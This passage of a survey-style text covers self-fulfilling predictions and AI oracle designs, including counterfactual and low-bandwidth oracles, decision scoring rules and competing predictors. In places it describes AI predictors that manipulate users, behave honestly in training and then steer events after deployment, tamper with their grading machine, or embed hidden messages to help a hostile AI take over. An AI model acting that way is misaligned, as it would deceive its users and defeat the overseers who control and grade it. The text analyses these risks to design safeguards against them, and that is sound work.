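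Researchers sometimes pass this incentive on deliberately. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure in which a developer deploys a range of models to see how people react, fits a mathematical model of the reaction, and then optimises the predictor against it. Few developers could fit such a model for the economy, but a platform with millions of users might be able to fit one for a narrow question.

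Hudson built a small simulation of this kind. A predictor forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user, who usually preferred the action with the best forecast, chose one. The training gradient ran through the user's choice. The predictor became very accurate about whichever action the user chose, because it steered the user towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing. The distortion reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the predictor gained by keeping the user from ever trying it.

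In a second experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate and stopped the gradient from flowing through the user's choice, which amounts to training on historical data from then on. Manipulation declined, but it did so faster and further when two different predictions competed on accuracy. The simulation is tiny, and Hudson built the incentive into it directly, so it is weak evidence of how often manipulation would arise by accident.

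### Selection among whole models

Developers also choose between trained models, and this selection can reward steering even if nobody writes down a reaction function. Krueger and colleagues studied this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. After every T training steps, an outer loop measures the copies' performance, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

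The paper calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". The researchers built two very simple "unit tests" to find out whether changing the training procedure alone could reveal an incentive.

One test is a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no randomness at the next step. Forecasting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts the extra error to make the next step easier.

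The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more immediate reward than cooperating, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent myopically, crediting each action only with its own immediate reward. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates has failed the test.

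The standard learners almost always passed both tests without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and the outer loop ran often. The loss and rewards were the same in both cases. The outer loop copied whole models that were doing well, and some were doing well because of their own earlier actions.

A longer time horizon explains part of this result. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that rewarded the sum of the last T rewards, agents cooperated only when T was above 1. But population-based training produced some cooperation even at T = 1, probably because an agent's current move correlates with its last one. A cooperator that switches to defecting earns ½ once, because it cooperated on the previous move, and then drops to −½, which is less than the cooperators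 around it earn.

Correlation between an agent's successive actions can cause the same failure without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time. Because it usually repeats its last action, most of its experience comes from cooperating after cooperating, which pays 0, or defecting after defecting, which pays −½, so cooperating appears to pay more. The failure required a contrived start, in which the first state was cooperation and the agent was given an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect, but the experiment shows that ignoring future rewards does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

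The paper's remedy is context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, a competitor gets the benefit. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

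The third experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raises their interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained under an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

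With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Below about 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop shifted their users less than the others did, and above it they shifted them more. Apparently only fairly good predictors could benefit from the incentive.

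Context swapping had no clear effect here on the shift under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly hindered learning. The copies of the audience become less alike over time, so a recommender that moves between them keeps serving users it has not adapted to. A real platform would have the same problem, since its users in different places differ from the start.

Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude picture of reality. They built the shifts into it, and the results depend on an audience that starts out evenly mixed and changes faster than its interests do. They still established that selection between models can reward influence that the training within each model does not reward.

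Ordinary business practice has the same structure. A company may give two recommenders to separate groups of users for a month and keep the one that predicts clicks better. If one wins because it made its users more predictable, the company will keep it even if nobody there knows why it won. Markets may select between companies in the same way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with enough influence over people's behaviour can use predictive models to steer people towards more profitable outcomes.

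Later theory further complicates such tests. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what can be learned about an app's future users from its existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true, which is misleading because the wider population does the opposite. The researchers prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but also find that retraining on the affected sample can improve generalization guarantees. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, when several companies retrain models on one shared population, the models may stabilize together or behave chaotically.

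### Partial agency and the Predict-O-Matic

In *Partial Agency*, a 2019 series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski argues that ordinary training works against manipulation by default. Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimisation that works through some channels and ignores others. The standard example is wanting true beliefs. A person with this goal is supposed to change their beliefs to match the world, although changing the world to match their beliefs would work just as well.

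Suppose a neural network could answer one question in a way that made the next question easier, but this manipulative answer was slightly less accurate. Gradient descent would weaken the parts of the network that produced it. When the network then did well on the next question, gradient descent would strengthen the parts that answered that question, which may not be the parts that made it easy. Demski compares parts that only answer the easier question to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it, and expects the manipulative parts to lose out over time.

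The bank run example roughly illustrates this with numbers. A newspaper that announces a 100% chance of a run has a 94.6% chance of causing one and scores 0.892. A small rival that nobody reads can report 94.6% and score 0.898. If scores determine influence, the rival gains influence relative to the newspaper until the newspaper can no longer cause runs. This works only because both make predictions about the same depositors. In population-based training or a test on separate groups of users, each model keeps the benefits of its own influence, so rivals can't exploit it.

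Demski's argument concerns influence on later questions. Myopic training is designed to remove the reward for such influence by crediting each answer only for its own score, but it doesn't necessarily stop a system from influencing the outcome it is currently predicting. Armstrong's oracle with 101 answers was scored only on its current error, and it still found a way to influence the outcome because it chose answers by trying them and comparing the results. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this kind of influence too, because it adjusts the model toward the answer it should have given.

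*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, one post in the series, is a story about a company with a general-purpose predictor. An intern worries that the machine will have to choose between several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician replies that it has no procedure for choosing. He says it only makes its outputs more like past observations and could circle or wander forever without reaching a fixed point. An economist compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by knowing what others do not. A trader who can influence events then has a reason to cause surprises and bet on them. That would make the world harder for everyone else to predict, whereas the danger suggested by the scoring rules is that a predictor would make the world more predictable. Demski doesn't endorse any character's forecast and intended the ending partly to suggest that none of them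 had got it right.

Demski also gives an exception to the argument about parasites. If one part of the network begins to plan, and both carries out the manipulation and gives the easy answer, the credit no longer goes to other parts. Such a part is an inner optimiser, a part of a trained system that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal.

### Searching over answers without a reward for it

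The post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that even a predictor trained only on past data might end up using its influence. In the post's scenario, nobody acts on the outputs during training, so the predictor never has a chance to manipulate anyone. A sufficiently capable predictor would still know that people will read its answers after deployment. Training would also have shaped all its internal decisions, such as which inputs to examine and when to stop thinking, to serve accuracy. Once the predictor can also improve accuracy by influencing people or taking over more computing power, the post argues, the natural generalisation is to do so. The author considers this a sensible default assumption but not a logical necessity.

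A reply under the post objects that careful credit assignment removes the pressure. Developers fit a model to past observations and do not ask it to make the world predictable. The reply proposes to describe what training selects for by a quantity like regret:

the model's loss on the data it causes − the lowest loss any model could have had on the same data.

Making the world easier to predict lowers both terms, so it gains the model little or nothing. By this measure the newspaper's 100% is slightly worse than 10%, because its regret is 0.006 rather than zero. The post's author replies that a system could also reduce its regret by making the data so random that no model could do better than guess. But a predictor whose data were nearly that random would still improve its immediate score by learning whatever pattern remained, so gradient descent would push it towards learning the pattern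 and away from making the data random.

The reply also argues that a planner that always recognises whether it is in training would first appear in the network as a clumsier one that sometimes guesses wrong, distorts a forecast and loses accuracy. Gradient descent would weaken it each time this happened. And if a model could behave well in training and then manipulate people, another could behave well in training and then crash, or display a picture of a paperclip. All three behaviours are equally consistent with the training data, so a good fit to that data is no reason to expect manipulation.

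The rejoinder is that fit to the training data gives no reason to expect the harmless model either. While a planner is too weak to manipulate anyone, it has no better option than to predict well. Once it understands its situation, it can keep predicting well until deployment, which makes it indistinguishable from an honest predictor during training. Which one appears depends on which kinds of solution gradient descent tends to find, and neither side has a theorem about that. The reply seems stronger for a predictor that learns gradually and makes visible mistakes than for a system that arrives at the idea of influencing people by reasoning about a situation its training never contained.

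A predictor might produce self-fulfilling forecasts without taking its own influence into account. Suppose it has no concept of itself but has learned that some AI system's forecasts tend to come true. It might then predict what that system would announce and announce the same thing.

Developers can test for selection between models, one of the four routes on Hudson's list, as Krueger and colleagues did, because the behaviour appears during selection. They can also withhold a prediction from anyone who might act on it until the outcome is known, so that the prediction can't affect the data later used to grade it. Neither measure works for a model that learned to search, or for one that generalises to steering only after deployment. The post that raised this worry lists a fix for each of the two problems before it, but only two question marks for this one.

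## Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer

A prediction that people read only after the event cannot influence it, but is also of no use to them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose withholding a few predictions at random and grading the oracle only on those. They call such a system a counterfactual oracle because it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from their control.

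### Erasing a few answers

Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that a machine can look up later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer o, and a random device determines whether people will see it. Usually they will, and the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before anyone reads o. Occasionally the device "erases" the answer, and no person ever sees it. In that case, an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule S.

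Write E for the event of erasure and I_E for an indicator that equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

and its average is

P(E) × (the average of S(F, o) in the cases where E happens).

The answer cannot change P(E), which depends only on the random device. It also cannot change F in the cases where the oracle is scored, because nobody reads the answer in those cases. Like a weather forecaster, the oracle therefore cannot affect the outcome it is scored on, so under a proper scoring rule its best answer is the expected value of F given E. An answer that tricks people into releasing the oracle gets no reward, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time they read it.

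Suppose a fuel company asks every week how likely a town's petrol stations are to run dry. With no forecast, the chance is 20%. If people read a forecast p, the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.85p, because they fill their tanks early when p is high. The table compares two oracles that are graded with the quadratic score. One is always graded, on answers that people read, and the other is a counterfactual oracle with a 1% erasure rate.

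| Forecast | Real chance if people read it | Average score, always graded | Average reward, 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | −0.202 | −0.0016 |
| 67% | 67% | −0.222 | −0.0038 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.050 | −0.0080 |

The oracle that is always graded does best by announcing 100%, which nearly empties the stations, while the counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 20%. Its score doesn't include the steering term from the previous section, because the chance used in the score no longer depends on the forecast.

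A low erasure rate shrinks all the rewards by the same factor, so it does not change which answer is best, but it leaves less data to learn from. If the company asks 50,000 questions a year, the automatic system grades about 500 of them. The typical error in estimating a 20% chance is about 1.8 percentage points from 500 outcomes, compared with 0.18 points from all 50,000. Someone who asks one question a day would wait an average of 100 days for the first graded answer. Past records can supply much of the missing data, since nobody had read the oracle's answers when those events happened.

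Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network correctly forecast 6, but the company earned 7.8 when people read it. A self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5.

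In the simulation described in the previous section, one oracle settled on a very inaccurate forecast of 4 and another found the hidden "hack" at 2.5. Armstrong later added a counterfactual oracle. On a tenth of the turns, the program replaced the public forecast with zero, and the oracle averaged the outcomes from those turns only. Its forecast soon settled at 1, the correct average for those turns. It had no incentive to use the hack, which has no effect when the program erases the forecast.

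People can ask only questions whose answers the automatic system can grade. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Within those limits, the oracle can answer many questions in one episode, and its total score is the sum of the scores for its answers.

The method also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the fuel company did so, the second oracle, graded only if both answers were erased, would predict 20%. People would read that, and the chance would become 27%. An intelligent first oracle would expect this and answer 27%, and in the 99% of cases when people read the first answer, the chance would become 33%. With enough replacement oracles, the first answer would approach the self-fulfilling 67%.

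### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its operators chose because they believe none can lead to its release. The list may contain only "yes" and "no", or every message that the operators think is too short to be dangerous.

For example, the oracle might be given a list of the companies on a stock exchange and asked to pick the one whose shares will do best next week. When the week is over, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well that company ranked. The reward must depend only on that one answer. If the oracle maximized its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

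This design can answer questions whose answers no machine could grade. To find the most promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

The short list limits how much harm an answer can do, but the oracle still has an incentive to steer the outcome. If it is asked whether a bank will fail, a bare "yes" could still start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

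Splitting a long answer between oracles can reintroduce the danger. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 messages, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can only check the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from its effect.

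### Erasure as ordinary training

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle in machine learning terms. Erasing an answer means selecting that question as an example for supervised learning, in which the known correct answer is called a label. The oracle's answer to a selected question stays hidden until the label exists, though the people who produce the label may see the question. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, so it can adapt as the world changes.

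Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* and stresses that the random draw takes place after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and the questions people use it for, so good behaviour on the training questions implies good behaviour on the others.

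Random erasure partly answers the previous section's worry about a model that predicts honestly in training and steers events after deployment. Such a model cannot distinguish the forecasts that will be graded from those that won't. If it distorts its forecasts, some of the distorted ones will be graded, and training will push against whatever produced them.

But the guarantee covers only average behaviour. At a 1% erasure rate, people would read 99 steering answers, on average, before the automatic system graded one. That may be tolerable for petrol forecasts, but not when a single answer can do permanent damage. A model that pursues its own goal may also give answers that score lower but gain it influence. Dai thinks it was wrong, or at least misleading, for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe without qualification, partly because training may not produce a model that optimises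 only its score on the current question.

The grading system is another weak point. Alex Turner, commenting on Dai's post, objected that a physical machine computes the loss, and a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with it. Dai replied that a memory buffer and a simple distance calculation offer much less to attack than a human reader does, but later conceded that even a model that aimed to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label could do so by changing the label. Developers would need a model that ignores any influence it has on the label, and Dai doubted that training would naturally produce one. Another commenter noted that gradient descent does not optimise for tampering, so the risk depends on which goals the model learns, which the erasure scheme doesn't settle.

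Christiano had also asked whether the oracle needs a reward at all, and Armstrong found that it does not. Take a predictor that reads a sequence of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever an erasure happens, a special symbol e enters the sequence. People then always ask for the best prediction of the next observation on the assumption that e has just appeared. This works if, after an e, the prediction makes no difference to what follows:

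P(next observation | history, e, p) = P(next observation | history, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. An ordinary sequence predictor can do this without a utility function, the formula that tells an agent what to maximise. It also offers a way to measure influence, by comparing the predictions with and without e. In the petrol example, the prediction with e is 20%, while without e the only consistent prediction is 67%. A large gap warns that announcing the second number would do much of the work of making it true.

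### When the unread world is the wrong one

People usually want to know about the world they live in, where they have read the answer. Heitzig raises this objection to recent proposals to ask AI systems only counterfactual questions. By the time someone reads the answer, the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, as the reader knew it would be when asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different world from the reader's. In the petrol example, someone who reads "20%" faces a chance of 27%.

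For many questions, though, people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose an owner asks about next year's profit, and the company is heading for a loss that nobody has noticed. A counterfactual oracle predicts the loss, and the owner prevents it. The forecast doesn't come true, but it gave the owner the warning they needed. A self-fulfilling forecast could be much worse. Armstrong imagines an oracle that predicts zero profit, which leads the owner to give up and close the company, making the forecast correct.

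Heitzig's objection is strongest where belief drives the outcome, as with a bank run or a new company looking for investors. In such cases, a counterfactual answer is only a starting point, and readers must work out for themselves how they and everyone else will react to it. The objection seems a fair criticism of the counterfactual oracle's usefulness, but it doesn't weaken the argument about incentives.

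The world in which nobody reads the answer may also be unusual. A fuel company that relies on a weekly forecast might send an extra tanker when one goes missing. The oracle would then correctly predict a low chance of a shortage in that world, but once people read that forecast, the company would not send the tanker. The more an organisation depends on the answers, the more its behaviour is likely to change without them. Deciding in advance what to do after an erasure, and keeping to it, makes the forecast easier to interpret, though the two worlds would still differ.

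Users may also stop erasing answers. Losing 1% of traffic forecasts would do little harm, but few people would want to lose the forecast for an approaching hurricane. If they exempt the most important questions, the oracle never trains on them, and Christiano's guarantee no longer covers them. If they stop erasing altogether, the world gradually becomes less like the oracle's training data. Participants in the forum debate suggested insurance that would compensate customers for an erased answer. Christiano expects the full scheme to be unnecessary in most cases and thinks methods with less overhead will often be enough. He values it mainly as evidence that a robust method exists and doesn't add too much overhead.

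### Other oracles and later systems

The proof assumes that the outcome cannot depend on any forecast when the device erases one. Another commenter under Dai's post pointed out that this may fail if several groups run counterfactual oracles with separate random devices. Suppose ten oracles forecast the petrol shortage and drivers react to the average of the forecasts they read. When one oracle's answer is erased, drivers have a 91% chance of being able to read all nine others. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. If all ten forecasts start at 20%, they rise to about 27%, then 33%, and eventually settle near 67%. No oracle gains by steering the drivers, but together they produce the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent.

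A shared random device that erased all ten answers at once would solve this, if the groups could agree to use one. Alternatively, each oracle could predict what would happen if everyone's answers were erased, including those that people will ask for later. In the forum discussion *Oracle paper*, Armstrong replied to a similar suggestion that it makes the reference world very improbable and strange. If 100 answers each have a 1% chance of erasure, the chance that all of them are erased is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. An oracle predicting events in such a world might reasonably attribute the erasures to a war or a sabotaged data centre rather than to chance.

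The same discussion raises the subtler possibility that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about what similar oracles have already done. If it gives a dangerous answer, others like it probably did too, and one of them may already be free and on its way to release the rest. The answer changes what the oracle expects, even though it doesn't affect the past. An oracle that counts only what its answer causes would not reason this way, so the design's safety depends partly on how the oracle makes decisions.

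AI systems that do not exist yet pose a further danger. Suppose people ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the report that a research team will write by the end of the year if nobody reads the prediction. In some possible futures, a hostile AI takes over before then and writes the report itself. An accurate prediction could then reproduce a message designed to manipulate its readers. If the chance of such a takeover is 1%, one in a hundred sampled reports would come from a hostile AI.

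Asking for less information reduces this risk. Suppose people ask only whether there is more than a 20% chance that the report will conclude that this line of research works. A hostile system that writes the report in 1% of cases can shift that chance by at most about one percentage point. If the oracle answers yes, the chance without a takeover is still above 19%, and if it answers no, that chance is at most 21%. The hostile system can therefore change the answer only when the chance without a takeover is close to 20%. Even then it controls only one bit, although repeated questions would give it more.

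Armstrong also analysed a case in which the oracle has an incentive to cooperate with a hostile AI. The oracle forecasts a number two days ahead, and the AI will take over the next day if the answer is erased. The AI could then read the stored forecast and set the number to match it, giving the oracle a perfect score. It might do this only for forecasts with a hidden message, perhaps in the last few digits, that would lead people to build such an AI sooner if they read it. The AI that would arrive sooner could make the same offer to an oracle consulted a day earlier, and so on back through time, as long as the forecast periods overlap.

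This chain works only if the hostile AI is willing to give something up in its own world to benefit a similar AI in a world where people did read the answer, which only some theories of rational choice recommend. The AI must also gain control before the forecast period ends. According to Armstrong, the chain can only speed up the arrival of an AI that was coming anyway, although he added that oracles able to cooperate with one another might create one directly. Short forecast periods make the chain harder to complete, and so would not using any oracle for N days after an N-day forecast is erased. Each measure works only if everyone with a powerful oracle follows it. Even so, the chain seems less worrying than the simpler case of the research report, where the oracle only has to predict correctly.

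### An oracle with no model of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 forum post, Steven Byrnes proposed a different way to stop an oracle from exploiting its influence, which is to build one that doesn't know it exists. The system would learn to predict data about the world but give itself no special place in its model. It might know from news reports about an AI project on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but with no concept of "me", it could not conclude that it was that project. Because it wouldn't connect its outputs with their effects, it couldn't plan to influence the world through them.

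To look for a cancer treatment, for example, people would ask such a system for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years, and then try the treatment it describes. Byrnes acknowledges that the system's answer may leave out something important. The scenario might "cure cancer" through a plague that kills everyone, and the answer may not mention the plague. Byrnes proposes asking follow-up questions about side effects and rejecting very improbable scenarios.

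A critic commenting on the post accepted that such an oracle would probably be safe, but argued that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so a good learner may discover its own influence without help. Byrnes hoped to keep the system from learning about itself by separating the variables that describe the world from those that describe the computation, but he agreed that the proposal was preliminary and withdrew one of its main examples.

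Removing the oracle's traces from the data would be hard too. Another commenter had worked at a company that removed personal details from customer data well enough to meet European legal standards. The company later found that it could still narrow a record down to about three people.

An oracle without a self-model could still make self-fulfilling predictions. As the previous section mentioned, this could happen if it learns that some trusted system's forecasts tend to come true. Suppose it predicts by writing a story about the future and revising it to be as plausible as possible. A story in which the trusted system is wrong looks implausible, so the oracle changes the forecast in the story or the events that follow until the two agree, which makes the result a fixed point. If the trusted system is the oracle itself, its readers receive a self-fulfilling forecast, even though the oracle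 never took its own influence into account.

Ordinary use can have the same result. If people repeatedly ask about the petrol shortage, and the oracle learns each time what the newspapers last printed, its answers will climb towards the self-fulfilling 67%. An oracle could take the same steps within a single calculation if it simulates a machine like itself, which simulates another in turn. At some depth the simulation runs out of computing power and produces no forecast, and each level above that predicts how people would react to the forecast from the level below.

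Byrnes suggests avoiding such loops by asking only for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. The wording of this counterfactual matters because an oracle told to assume only that it does not exist might predict that people would build another one and ask it the same question, which would recreate the loop. Assuming that nobody can read any oracle's predictions prevents this, but the answer then describes a world even less like the one in which people will use it.

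## Forecasting the results of each possible decision

A decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. If the forecasts affect the world only through the decision, they cannot change what would happen under any given option. The counterfactual oracle is a special case in which the decision is to ignore the answer.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. With repeated retraining, the forecast would alternate between 90% and 20%. A predictor that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest value that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.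 Both conditional forecasts, 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, are correct, and together they show that the hospital should provide it.

But the hospital can check only the forecast for the option it takes. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts lead the hospital to give extra care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. If the predictor instead claims a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.09 for its accurate forecast of a 90% risk without it. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives the care. The predictor can therefore still influence which decision the hospital makes, even though it can no longer influence what follows from that decision.

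### A lie that nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm described this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a user chooses between two actions, of which the better succeeds with a probability of 50% and the worse with a probability of 25%. The user takes whichever action has the higher forecast and grades that forecast with the logarithmic rule. An honest forecaster expects

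0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.

If the forecaster says the better action has only a 20% chance and is honest about the worse one, the user takes the worse one. The forecaster then expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one forecaster and the user always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can always make the forecaster prefer to lead the user to the best action and describe that action honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives the same score for correctly predicting a failure as for correctly predicting a success.

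When an action can only succeed or fail, honest forecasts score lowest on average if the chance of success is 50%. The forecaster would therefore rather the user take an action that succeeds 25% of the time, or never, than one that succeeds half the time.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a single agent that learned from its scores while the user always took the action that looked best. Depending on its initial parameters, the agent learned either to report accurately or to understate the value of some actions but not others.

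Researchers have found a way out by dropping each of the three conditions in turn.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) let the user choose partly at random. They study decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which traders bet on the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on options not taken. In their example, a manager wants to hire the developer who is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. Correcting A's forecast earns the expert nothing if the manager hires B, so the expert gains by pushing B's forecast below 70% to get A hired.

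Their solution is to divide the score by the probability that the user would take the action. Suppose the user in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The forecaster is scored on the other action only 1% of the time, but that score is multiplied by 100. On average, the forecaster therefore receives the full score for both forecasts, whichever action looks better. Honest forecasts now earn −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 on average, while understating the better action earns −1.479.

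Chen and colleagues also prove that this works only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the user never takes a particular action, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can make both strictly prefer to report what they believe.

This requirement is severe when some options are terrible. A hospital can't commit to withholding care from one patient in a hundred to keep its predictor accurate, and if the predictor predicts that the hospital will back out, the incentive to misreport returns. Making the bad option rarer doesn't help much, because the scores become more extreme. If the user takes the worse action 1% of the time, a forecaster that correctly gives it a 25% chance of success loses about 139 points when the user takes it and it succeeds. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very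 large amounts of training data, and that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) removes the need to choose actions at random by grading forecasts against a proxy instead of the eventual outcome. In the simplest version, the proxy is information the user already holds. The user can then always take the action that looks best, but the scheme needs a suitable proxy, or further forecasters to supply one.

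### Paying the forecaster in the user's own terms

A user who prefers success to failure could use a rule that rewards the expert more for success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer identify all such rules for an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. All of them amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project.

In a simple version, the expert reports the expected value m of the recommended action and receives

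m × y − m²/2,

where y is the value the user actually gets. This is like buying m shares that each pay y, at a price that starts at zero and rises with every share. An expert who wants to make money keeps buying until the price equals what a share is worth, which reveals the expected value. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, recommending the action with a 50% chance earns 0.125 on average, and recommending the one with a 25% chance earns about 0.031. The expert now wants the user to choose well. For the same reason, the user must never let an expert bet against the project.

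The user learns little else, however. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule with good incentives for the recommendation cannot strictly reward honesty about anything in the forecast beyond its expected value. Any reward for the details gives the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad one leads to a single bad outcome. A quadratic score, scaled so that a perfect forecast gets 1, would give an honest forecast 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

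Seeing at least two independent results of the chosen action can loosen this limit, because it lets the user subtract the error-only penalty described earlier, which averages zero for an honest forecast however uncertain the action's result is. The expert then does best by recommending the best action and describing it honestly. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that some rules achieve both aims, but that no rule can strictly reward honesty about the actions a utility-maximising user doesn't take.

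For AI safety, the larger worry is that the method rewards the system according to its user's satisfaction. Hudson objects that users would have to specify what they value, which is often hard, and that the outcome might change their values or their ability to report them. The system could also gain by threatening or deceiving the user. In the method's defence, users don't need to write down their values in advance, only to rate the one outcome that happens, which may be easier than comparing long lists of probabilities. But a system that benefits from a good rating is no longer just a predictor, so the method gives up much of what made oracles appealing.

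### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's proposal, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, keeps the symmetric rule and lets the user always take the best-looking action. It changes the number of predictors. Each makes a forecast for every action, and its score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors.

Here, s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the real distribution of outcomes for that action. The scores always add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so the gain cancels out.

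If the predictors disagree about an action, the user believes the more favourable forecast. With two predictors, A and B, Othman and Sandholm's example gives these expected scores:

| Reports | Action the user takes | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
| A gives the better action 20%, B is honest | Better | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both give the better action 20% | Worse | 0 | 0 |
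| A gives the worse action 60%, B is honest | Worse | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| Both give the worse action 60% | Worse | 0 | 0 |

When both predictors understate the value of the better action, either can switch to the truth, which makes the user take that action and earns the honest predictor 0.223 points. When both exaggerate the value of the worse action, either can correct its forecast and gain 0.253 points. The user's choice stays the same because the user still believes the other forecast. A predictor that lies alone loses points, so it would do better to tell the truth.

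The general proof follows the same steps. In an equilibrium, no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own report. An honest predictor never scores below zero on average, because no rival can beat the truth on average. Since the scores add up to zero, every predictor must score exactly zero in equilibrium. Any lie that leads the user away from the best action lets some predictor score above zero, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. Hudson concludes that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and all predictors describe it honestly.

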